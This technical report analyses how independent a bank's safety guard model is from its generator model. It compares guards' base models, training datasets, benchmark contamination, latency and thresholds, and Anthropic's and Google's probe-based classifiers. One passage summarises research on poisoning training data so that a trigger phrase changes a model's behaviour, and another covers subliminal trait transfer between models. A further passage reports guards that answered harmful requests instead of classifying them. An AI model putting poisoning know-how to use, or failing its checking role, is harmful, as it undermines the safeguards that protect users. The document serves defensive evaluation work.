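| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 (Google) | Human raters, mostly on synthetic text |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | Granite 3.0 (IBM) | Human annotators, plus synthetic data |
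| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Mostly votes among Qwen models |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | No dataset named |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | GPT-4 (OpenAI), with human checks |
| Aegis Guard | NVIDIA | Llama Guard (Meta) | Human annotators for NVIDIA's Aegis dataset |
| ThinkGuard | Two Californian universities | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | People, with explanations by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model |
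| Sangfor's guard | Sangfor | Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | Sangfor's security team, public benchmarks and synthetic data |

Meta, Google, IBM, Alibaba and OpenAI built their guards on their own base models, so a bank that pairs IBM's guard with Google's generator gets base models from two makers. The other suppliers in the table built theirs on another developer's model. NVIDIA, for instance, made Aegis Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *THINKGUARD*). A bank that used Aegis Guard to check a Llama generator would have a contract with NVIDIA for a guard derived from Meta's models.

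The security company Sangfor also sells a guard built on another company's model, Alibaba's Qwen3 1.7B. Sangfor put the guard into production in March 2026 (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*). If a customer's generator is a larger Qwen3 model, the guard and generator come from different suppliers but belong to the same model family. They start from different weights because they differ in size, but Alibaba made both base models. Ming and colleagues also rebuilt the guard on other bases, including a Llama model, and found that their training method still worked, so such a customer could reasonably ask Sangfor for a version with a different base.

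These studies don't measure how much a shared base raises the rate of joint failure. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on wrong exam answers, which suggests that it has some effect. There is also evidence that a base model's behavior can survive fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that two guards sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it. One of NVIDIA's guards did so in 13.6% of its responses and one of IBM's in 11.1%. Young suggests that the guards were reverting to their original training as chat assistants. He counted these cases with an automatic check for long, conversational replies and verified only a sample by hand.

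A guard can also descend from several companies' models. Wen and colleagues built ThinkGuard from Llama Guard 3, using human safety labels from a public dataset called BeaverTails. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, itself a version of Llama, explain each label, then trained the guard to produce similar explanations. If the bank used ThinkGuard, it could choose a generator from Meta, OpenAI or DeepSeek and its two models would still be related.

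### Shared datasets and borrowed labels

Even guards with unrelated base models can be trained on the same examples. IBM built Granite Guardian on its own base model but took training prompts from conversations published by Anthropic, as Meta did for the first Llama Guard. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) paired those prompts with replies from two IBM models and one Mistral AI model, producing 7,000 pairs. IBM had three people label each pair independently. The researchers trained an early version of the guard on these labels, used it to find examples where its predictions were uncertain, and sent 1,000 of those to the annotators.

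Alibaba relied much more on its own models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard training set of more than 1.19 million examples. The team labelled the unlabelled ones by having several Qwen models vote. Compared with human labels, the results scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The team later used Qwen3-32B to help correct the labels. Voting can't remove mistakes that most Qwen models make, and if the bank used a Qwen generator, the generator and the guard could share those mistakes.

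Training labels can also link a guard to another supplier's model, even when the two suppliers' base models are unrelated. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and has a Mistral base, but Han, Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label most of its training data (*WildGuard*, 2024). The guard may therefore have learned some of GPT-4's blind spots about what counts as harmful, which would make it a less independent check on an OpenAI generator.

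The choice of dataset can affect a guard's performance more than the choice of base model. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of a guard from the same Llama 3.1 base, each with a different public dataset and a teacher model trained on that dataset. The table gives the three versions' F1 scores out of 100.

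| Training dataset | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the dataset it had trained on. Training data changed scores on WildGuardMix by up to 15 points. Islam and colleagues also list earlier guards that other researchers had trained on WildGuardMix. One with a Google base scored 87.0 on that dataset, and one with a Meta base scored 88.2. Similar scores don't prove that two guards miss the same prompts, but a bank comparing two guards should ask about their datasets as well as their base models.

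Guards from different suppliers sometimes miss the same content because none was trained on examples of it. Ming and colleagues tested eight open guards, including ones from Alibaba, Meta and Google, on false claims about territorial sovereignty, and none scored above 28. Sangfor's own guard scored 21.6 until its developers added examples of this category to its training data, which raised the score to 99.0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to guards designed mainly for English, since the test mixed Chinese and English, and other suppliers may not intend their guards to cover this category. Still, switching among those eight guards wouldn't have closed the gap.

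### Why public test scores can mislead

Suppliers and researchers test guards on many of the same public datasets, sometimes including data the guard was trained on. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard* lists an F1 of 0.956 for the guard on WildGuardMix, with a contamination warning because the guard was trained on that dataset. WildGuard scores between 0.811 and 0.861 on three other collections of harmful content.

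Young (2025) looked for the same problem by comparing ten guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The margin of error for the new prompts is about ±8.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop.

However, the two sets also differ in how many harmless prompts they contain, with about 500 in the public set and only 10 in the new one. A guard that lets nearly everything through would therefore do much better on the public set, even if it had never seen any of the prompts. Young's published totals allow an estimate of how each guard did on harmful prompts alone. The last two columns are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard classified the 10 harmless new prompts.

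| Guard | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

These figures are approximate, partly because Young's breakdown by source contains 100 more harmless prompts than his stated total. They still show that the mix of prompts accounts for most of the 26-point fall for Llama Guard 3, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The mix accounts for little of Qwen3Guard's fall.

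Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have seen some of the public prompts in training, but says he can't prove it. The guard may instead have learned the style of public test prompts, which tend to ask for harmful things openly. The new prompts often presented the request as business or research, so they may have been harder. Some were also debatable, such as one asking what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider reasonable. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but a guard that follows a different policy could disagree with them without malfunctioning.

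Better evidence would come from rewriting the public prompts in a business style and writing new prompts in the public style. If Qwen3Guard failed mainly on the rewritten prompts, style would be the more likely cause, but if it failed on all the new prompts, memorisation would be more plausible. Ming and colleagues' results suggest that novelty alone isn't enough to make the guard fail. Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 ranged from 21 to 93 across six kinds of threat taken largely from Sangfor's live traffic.

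Newer benchmarks don't necessarily solve the problem. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on 1,993 prompts, but drew those prompts from two existing public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.4. A DeepSeek, a Qwen and a Kimi model voted on the labels, and people stepped in only when the models failed to quote usable evidence. If the Qwen model and one of the others made the same mistake as Qwen3Guard on a prompt, the benchmark would count the guard's answer as correct.

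The bank's two suppliers may both have prepared for the same public tests. Supplier A's generator may refuse the well-known prompts and supplier B's guard may block them, while both handle a new kind of request badly. The bank would then measure few joint failures on public prompts but have many more in use.

### Poisoned data and where separation contains it

Suppliers also train base models on large amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. An attacker can poison this data by publishing documents that teach a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. Many people assumed that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison.

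Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) challenged the assumption that models trained on more data take more poisoned documents to compromise. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger phrase, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Making a model produce gibberish is a simpler change than making it lenient about one kind of harm, and much larger models may behave differently.

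If suppliers A and B both collect the same 250 poisoned documents, buying from both does not keep the poison out of the bank's models. For both models to fail together, the poison would also have to survive B's fine-tuning of the guard, make the generator produce harmful output, and make the guard miss it. The bank sends the guard each question together with the answer, so a trigger phrase in a customer's question would reach both models. If the phrase only made the guard produce gibberish, the result would depend on whether the bank blocks or passes messages that get no usable verdict.

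Public safety datasets could be a more direct way to influence guards. They are much smaller than a web corpus (WildGuardMix, for example, has about 92,000 examples), and guards learn what to allow from their labels. If someone changed the labels for one topic, every supplier that trained on the altered copy could end up with a guard that is lenient on that topic.

Separate suppliers offer more protection when the tampering happens inside one company. This could happen to Sangfor's guard, because Sangfor uses live traffic to find threats the guard misses and then trains it on new examples of them. An attacker might send misleading messages to try to corrupt that training. Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each threat, partly to make this harder. Sangfor also retrains from the original base model each time, so it can discard a bad update and return to the previous version.

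If a poisoned guard update got through anyway, the customer's generator would still refuse whatever it refused before. But if someone tampered with Qwen3 at Alibaba before Sangfor downloaded it, the change could reach both Sangfor's guard and a customer's Qwen3 generator. The pairing therefore protects the customer only against tampering that happens after Sangfor downloads Qwen3.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

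Suppliers may also pass on a trait that nobody planted. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the result. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite. Filtering the data for mentions of the trait can't prevent this, because the data contains none.

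Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. They also showed mathematically that, under certain conditions, training a student on the outputs of a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. On this account, supplier B could train its guard on text from supplier A's generator without risking subliminal learning, provided the guard had a different base.

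Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, dispute that a shared base is necessary. They used small open models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the animal preference. They counted how often a student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's preferred animal. The last column gives the typical increase in probability in those cases.

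| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

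So a different base greatly weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to find out whether transfer was possible, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often it happens in practice. Occasional increases were much larger than the median, reaching 18.9 points between Pythia and OLMo. Swapping the teacher and student could also change the size of the effect considerably.

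Results with numbers may predict poorly what happens with guards, which learn mostly from ordinary language. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered text. Ordinary text can carry more meaning than numbers, so a filter may miss clues to the trait. The explanations that GPT-4o wrote for ThinkGuard are closer to ordinary text than to lists of numbers.

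Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile even between models with the same base. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the model's weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their main experiments, transfer was strongest when this addition was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its responses when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

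Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't always a product of LoRA. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with a Qwen model over 40 times as large, which may partly explain the difference. The choice of measure can matter too. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 when they looked at the answers it wrote, but Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, detected transfer in a Llama 3.1 model by measuring small changes in the probabilities of possible answers. A preference can grow without becoming strong enough to change what the model usually writes.

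Zhao and Zhong also found that students often pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In their experiments, which all used teachers and students with the same base, some other trait gained more than the teacher's in 75% of cases. If leniency spreads similarly, a supplier worried that a teacher is too lenient about investment tips should also test the new guard on loans and insurance.

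These experiments tested preferences, so they don't show how far a guard would inherit a generator's leniency, but they give the bank some reason to prefer a guard whose base is unrelated to its generator and to any model that wrote the guard's training data. If Cloud and colleagues are right, an unrelated base removes the risk, though Tang and colleagues' results suggest it only reduces the risk. If Nief and colleagues' findings apply to guards, a guard with a related base may also be safe if the supplier fine-tunes all its weights or gives it a prompt unlike the one used in training. But a guard normally runs with the prompt it was trained on, so the bank shouldn't rely on the second condition.

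Sangfor's guard has some protection by all three accounts. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, which don't share the guard's base model, generate most of the new examples, and Sangfor fine-tunes all the guard's weights. The guard can still learn ordinary mistakes in those examples, such as a wrong label, as any model can.

### What a deployer can find out

The bank can often identify a guard's base model from its full name. Young lists one of NVIDIA's guards as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3, which reveals its Llama base, but shortens this to Nemotron-Safety-8B in his results. A product name on an invoice may be shorter still. Mozilla.ai's page for WildGuard gives the vendor and licence but not the base model, so the bank would have to consult the original paper. If the weights are public, the bank can also inspect the files that describe the model's architecture and vocabulary, which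 it can't do for a guard that runs only as a remote service.

Training data is harder to trace. The Qwen Team gives its dataset's size, mix of languages and many of the models used to make it, which is more than some suppliers publish. But its account of how it made the prompts omits the source of the initial examples. Ming and colleagues report that Sangfor's first version used about 200,000 records, mostly from Sangfor's own security team, but they don't give the share from public benchmarks. Outsiders can't compare the web text used to train most commercial base models. Tang and colleagues could separate the effects of data and starting weights because they used models whose developers had published unusually complete records.

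The bank should therefore ask supplier B which exact base model it used, which other models wrote or labelled the training examples, and which public datasets it trained on. It should also ask to be told when any of these change. Sangfor went through six versions of its guard in about three months, so a description of a guard's origins can quickly go out of date. If B won't answer, the bank can still write its own test prompts and keep them private. Those tests can show which harmful answers both models let through, but not whether the cause is a shared base, shared labels or a gap in everyone's data.

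## How mixed-supplier pairs run in production, and what own-supplier guards can see

After choosing a guard, the bank has to connect it to supplier A's generator and keep the two working together. Cloud services and open-weight models make this fairly easy. But supplier A's own guard can receive information that supplier B's guard never gets, so the bank also has to consider what it loses by choosing supplier B.

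### Connecting a guard to another company's generator

The bank can rent a guard as a cloud service that accepts text from any source. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has offered one since July 2024. According to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations* (2024), its ApplyGuardrail interface can check requests and answers for custom models and models from other companies. The bank would set up a policy in AWS, listing topics to refuse, harmful content to filter and personal data to remove. Its gateway could then send text to AWS to be checked against that policy. AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* explains that the check doesn't run a generator. AWS lists OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini among the generators the service can guard.

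Some gateways can make these calls themselves. API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes one that calls AWS before or after contacting the generator, and can reject a message before the generator receives it. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Bedrock Guardrails* covers software that gives AWS's service the same interface as other guards. Switching guards then takes little new code, but the policy stays in AWS, so the bank would have to recreate it for the new guard. If the bank also rented A's generator through AWS, its guard and generator could have different makers but would share a host.

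The bank could instead run an open-weight guard on its own machines, as Uber does. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber uses Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general-purpose model, to check what customers send to its AI agents and what the agents reply. This is a mixed-supplier pair whenever the agent's generator comes from a company other than Alibaba. The paper tests the guard alone, so it measures the guard's speed and accuracy but not its independence from the generator.

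### How much delay a guard adds

Uber wanted 90% of guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic serve remotely couldn't meet this target consistently, because the round trip to an outside service took too long. Uber therefore compared five open-weight models that it could run itself. The table shows the share of requests each one approved. The column for harmless requests gives a range because those requests came in three sets.

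| Guard | Harmless requests approved | Off-topic requests approved | Attacks approved | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 1% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 5% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 0% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 0.5% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 5% | 11% | 81 ms |

Uber chose the guard that approved the most attacks because the three smaller models blocked too many ordinary customers and Qwen3-VL-30B was too slow for the time limit. Qwen3-VL-30B approved about half as many attacks as the chosen guard, so the time limit left Uber with a somewhat less safe guard.

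The chosen model is fast for its size because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its verdict is also a single token, and about 93% of its input is fixed instructions that the server can process once and reuse. In a later load test of the production setup, the median call took 19–25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took more than 104 milliseconds at 50 requests per second. These figures exclude network and application time, and the test limited inputs to 4,096 tokens.

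Uber runs its checks in series. The guard has to approve a request before the agent starts work, and approve the reply before the customer sees it, so two 60-millisecond checks add 120 milliseconds. The bank could save most of the first 60 by starting A's generator while B's guard checks the question, and holding back the answer until the verdict arrives, but it would then pay for some answers that it discards. Running the two in parallel would also be unsafe for an assistant that can move money, because a transfer might go through before the verdict.

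Streaming increases the computation needed to check an answer. Suppose a customer's question has 500 tokens, the answer has 1,000, and the guard checks after every 200 tokens of the answer. If it rereads the whole exchange each time, it processes 5,500 tokens, compared with 1,500 for one check at the end. A guard that keeps its earlier calculations avoids most of this repetition. The bank can set this up on its own machines, but with a remote guard, the option depends on what B's service supports and charges for.

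### When the guard gives no verdict

A guard can fail to reach a verdict even when its server is working. In She, Peterson and colleagues' *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, used as a guard with high reasoning effort, ran out of tokens before reaching a verdict in around 20% of cases. Inputs can also be too long. Uber rejects prompts over its length limit, 2.1% of the total, before the guard processes them.

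The gateway must then either pass the message unchecked or block it. Passing it keeps the service running but gives attackers a reason to send messages that make the guard time out. Blocking it is safer, but the service works only when both models do. If A's generator and B's guard are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, the pair is available about 99.8% of the time, with about twice the downtime of either model alone.

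When B's service doesn't respond, the bank could let through an unchecked answer about branch opening hours but block an unchecked transfer. It could also keep a small guard on its own machines for these outages. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers that need only 371 to 548 megabytes of memory, and the best of them caught 91% of attacks from datasets outside its training data.

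These choices affect how the bank should read published error rates. Uber reports that its guard wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate traffic in production. Most overlong prompts are probably legitimate, so counting them all as blocked would raise the figure above 1%. Before comparing suppliers, the bank should ask whether their error rates include messages that the guard never judged.

### Setting the threshold and writing the policy

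Many guards produce a score, and the deployer chooses how high it has to be before the gateway blocks a message. Suppliers can choose very different default settings. The table uses results from Zizzo and colleagues' test on 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts. The last column is calculated from the published precision, the share of flagged prompts that were malicious.

| Guard | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
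|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 2 | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| Small classifier trained for the study | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 | 94.4% | 5.2% |

These are old versions, and the researchers work for IBM, which makes Granite Guardian. Still, the results show why the bank can't choose a guard from its catch rate alone. In a million harmless messages like these, Granite Guardian would have flagged about 52,000 and Microsoft's service about 3,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made its comparison fairer by setting each of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real chats. The bank could set each guard to flag the same share of its own traffic, then compare how many harmful answers each one misses.

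For a guard that reads a written policy, the wording can matter as much as the model. When Pal and colleagues gave Uber's guard only a general description of each agent, it approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. With a list of what each agent was allowed to do, revised once after studying the guard's mistakes, that share fell to 4.7%. The share of legitimate messages it blocked stayed below 4%. A list of forbidden requests alone was much less effective. It caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of requests outside the agent's job.

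The comparison favours the list of permitted tasks, because Pal and colleagues used that list to decide which messages were acceptable. The guard with only a general description was marked against rules it had not been given. But if the bank bought B's guard and left the default policy in place, its guard would lack the bank's rules too.

### How the choice of generator affects the guard

She and her colleagues tested how stable a guard's verdicts are when a system retrieves documents to help answer a question. They collected 54,179 answers to 6,795 harmful queries, using eight generators made by Meta, Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI. Five guards judged each answer twice, first with only the original question and then with the question plus retrieved Wikipedia passages. Since the answer was the same both times, the verdict should not have changed.

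The guards changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases on average, from about 5% for the most stable guard to 15% for the least stable. People checked 150 of the changes and found that 64% replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. Using high reasoning effort or telling the guards to ignore the passages helped only a little. The bank could avoid much of the problem by checking retrieved documents separately and leaving them out when the guard checks the answer.

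Stability also depended on which generator wrote the answer. Answers from Google's Gemma 7B caused the fewest changed verdicts for Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 4, but the most for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Some generators may refuse more often than others, and a plain refusal is probably easy to judge, but that can't fully explain why the guards differed on the same Gemma answers. Both Meta and OpenAI are outside suppliers to a Gemma user, so using a separate supplier did not guarantee stability either.

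A guard that approved everything would never change its verdict, so a stable guard isn't necessarily accurate. The study therefore shows only that a guard's results with one generator may not hold for another, not that B's guard will miss more of A's harmful answers than of another generator's. Cunningham and colleagues were less concerned about this and compared guards protecting different Claude models, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But those generators all came from one company, and the bank's alternatives to A would be much more varied.

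### Testing again after an update

The bank needs to retest the pair when either supplier changes its model, but a generator update takes more work. If B updates the guard, the bank can run the new version on harmful answers it has already collected. If A updates the generator, those old answers may no longer represent what it produces, so the bank needs people to read thousands of new answers and find the harmful ones.

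Sangfor's system, which Ming and colleagues describe, adapts the company's guard to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand. On gambling requests, for example, the original guard caught 42.6% of harmful messages and wrongly blocked 17.8% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 98.9% of harmful messages and wrongly blocked 1.5% of harmless ones.

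Sangfor deploys an updated guard only if it scores at least 95 on F1 for the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90, the system generates new training data. Scores in between lead to another round of training. These rules still allow some losses elsewhere. The gambling update lowered the guard's score on OpenAI's public moderation test from 77.8 to 73.8, although the next version recovered most of the drop. A customer who relied on the guard for the topics in that test could have had more errors for a while, even though the update worked as intended.

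Uber first runs a new policy in shadow mode, where it judges live traffic but doesn't block anything. Uber then applies the new policy to part of the traffic before replacing the old one, which it can restore if something goes wrong. Pal and colleagues warn that disagreement between the two policies only identifies messages that people should check. It doesn't measure either policy's error rate, and both policies could be wrong about a message on which they agree. The bank could do the same with a new version of B's guard if B lets it keep running the old one.

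### What a supplier can use inside its own generator

Supplier A can use more than the text: it has its generator's activations, its private records of attacks on that generator, and its knowledge of what will change in the next version. It can also give its guard the generator's full reasoning, but customers who rent a model often see only a summary. Anthropic's and Google's results show how much access to activations helps, but they don't measure the benefit of reading the hidden reasoning.

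Anthropic's guards screen for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate classifiers for requests and answers, which increased computation by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues developed three successors. One is a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. Another uses a small text classifier to screen all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The latest starts with a probe on the generator and sends only suspicious exchanges to a text classifier.

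| Anthropic's guard | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Attempted attacks | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

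The savings in computing are clear, as Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the latest guard adds only about 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain. If the latest guard were no better than the first, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The latest guard also flags slightly more production traffic than the two designs just before it. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% rate with the 0.38% published for the first system, but their own version of that first design flagged only 0.073%.

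The probe in this system reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes. Training it is difficult because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score after every token. An exchange that ends harmfully may start with several harmless sentences. If training treated every token as harmful, the probe would learn to give ordinary openings high harm scores. Anthropic therefore gives more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also averages scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token doesn't dominate.

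If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text. The two scores are then combined:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · text classifier score

In a month-long test on live traffic, the guard ran alongside the live system without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier.

The combination works well partly because the probe and text classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers of different sizes. Anthropic trained all three guards on similar data, so a different kind of input made their errors less alike without a change of supplier. Similarly, Yang found that fixed rules complemented a model better than another company's model did. But Anthropic didn't include a guard from another supplier, which might also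 have differed from its text classifiers. The lower correlation is also between two guards, so it doesn't show that the probe is independent of the generator whose activations it reads.

Google has also put probes into production for Gemini, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes how similar the two companies' designs are. Kramár and colleagues compared two ways of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, a probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the same model reading requests as a text guard.

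| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text guard | Google's selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short harmful requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in long inputs missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Harmful conversations over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |

The two guards had different strengths even though they relied on the same underlying model. This helps explain why Google got better results by sending the probe's uncertain cases to Flash.

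The simplest probe missed 99.1% of harmful requests in long inputs, because one request barely changes an average taken over hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. The probe Google selected instead uses the highest score from any short stretch of text. Google trained it only on short inputs, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training costs.

### Whether an outside guard can do as well

An outside supplier could copy much of Anthropic's progress, because the classifier that reads whole exchanges and the two-stage text system both need only text. The two-stage system cost 72% less than the original. Testers found 0.009 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in it, compared with 0.005 in the version with a probe, but the two had only six vulnerabilities between them, so the difference could easily be chance. Expert testers outside the main programme found jailbreaks that worked on most of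 the target questions in the two-stage system, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

Google's text guard, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also did about as well overall as Google's selected probe. Gemini scored 2.04% and the probe 2.64%, with wide error bars, on a combined error rate that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Text guards may do worse when a request is disguised. Kramár and colleagues cite a study in which probes defended better than language models against requests written in cipher.

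The own-supplier guard's clearest advantage is therefore that it needs less computing. Anthropic's two-stage text system used eight times as much computing as the version with a probe. If the 23% overhead of the first design is a fair baseline, the text system adds about 6% to the computing needed to run the generator, and the version with a probe adds less than 1%. In earlier work on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic found that a guard reusing the generator's internal calculations needed only one extra layer's worth of computing and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%.

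B could narrow this gap with its own probe if the bank ran an open-weight generator. The probe would work only with that generator, so B would have to retrain it whenever the bank changed models. A can prepare a new probe before releasing a new generator, but B would have to wait until the weights were public.

The main advantage of an outside guard is that the bank can choose what the guard looks for. Anthropic's system covers weapons and Google's study covers cyberattacks, so an answer that explains how to sign in to a brother's account falls outside the scope of both. A supplier has a strong reason to build guards against the most dangerous uses of its generator, but much less reason to learn one bank's rules about powers of attorney.

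### Combining the two

If A already runs a guard inside its service, adding B's gives the bank both an own-supplier guard and an independent one. A's guard can focus on severe misuse, where access to the generator's activations saves the most money, while B's guard checks for impersonation, unsuitable investment tips and leaks of personal data.

If B used an efficient two-stage text system, the two guards together would add roughly 7% to the generator's computing costs, judging by Anthropic's figures. B's price could be much higher than its computing cost, and a remote guard would add network delay. The bank would also have to handle false refusals from both guards. It can adjust B's threshold, but it may be unable to overrule A's guard when that guard blocks a legitimate question. The bank's logs should record which guard blocked each message so complaints reach the right supplier.

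The bank could save more if A agreed to share its probe's score. The gateway would then send B only the exchanges that the probe flagged, as Anthropic does with its own text classifier. Suppose 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful and B's guard misses 10% of the harmful exchanges it checks. Checking everything takes a million calls and misses 100 harmful exchanges. If the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, including 97% of the harmful exchanges, B handles 55,000 calls. The probe misses 30 harmful exchanges and B's guard misses 97 of the other 970, for a total of 127.

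That is a large saving for 27 more misses, but it makes the bank's outside guard depend on A. A's probe failed to flag the 30 exchanges that B never receives, and B's guard might have caught most of them. Checking a random 1% of the remaining traffic would add about 9,450 calls and probably include none of the 30. The bank would do better to send B every exchange about account access or transfers, regardless of the probe's score, and use the score to save money on the rest.

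## Cases in which a supplier's decision or failure changed a deployment

For the bank's pair to keep working, suppliers A and B must also keep offering their models on terms the bank accepts, and the software and machines in between must work. Tests of the two models' errors cannot measure these conditions. In 2026, several events showed how a deployer can lose, or nearly lose, a model it relies on.

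These events involved generators or the software around them. Companies and reporters have not disclosed any that involved a guard and a generator from different suppliers, so applying these events to the bank's guard requires some inference.

| Event in 2026 | Notice to customers | Effect on models already in use |
|---|---|---|
| The US government restricts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | None | All customers lost both models, most of them for at least 19 days |
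| OpenAI gives notice to the coding tool Cursor, 28 August | 76 days | None; OpenAI reversed the decision on 2 December |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | None | None reported |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | None | None, but a planned upgrade didn't arrive |
| OpenAI discloses a flaw in a widely used compression tool, 23 October | Does not apply | No attack reported |

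### A generator withdrawn overnight

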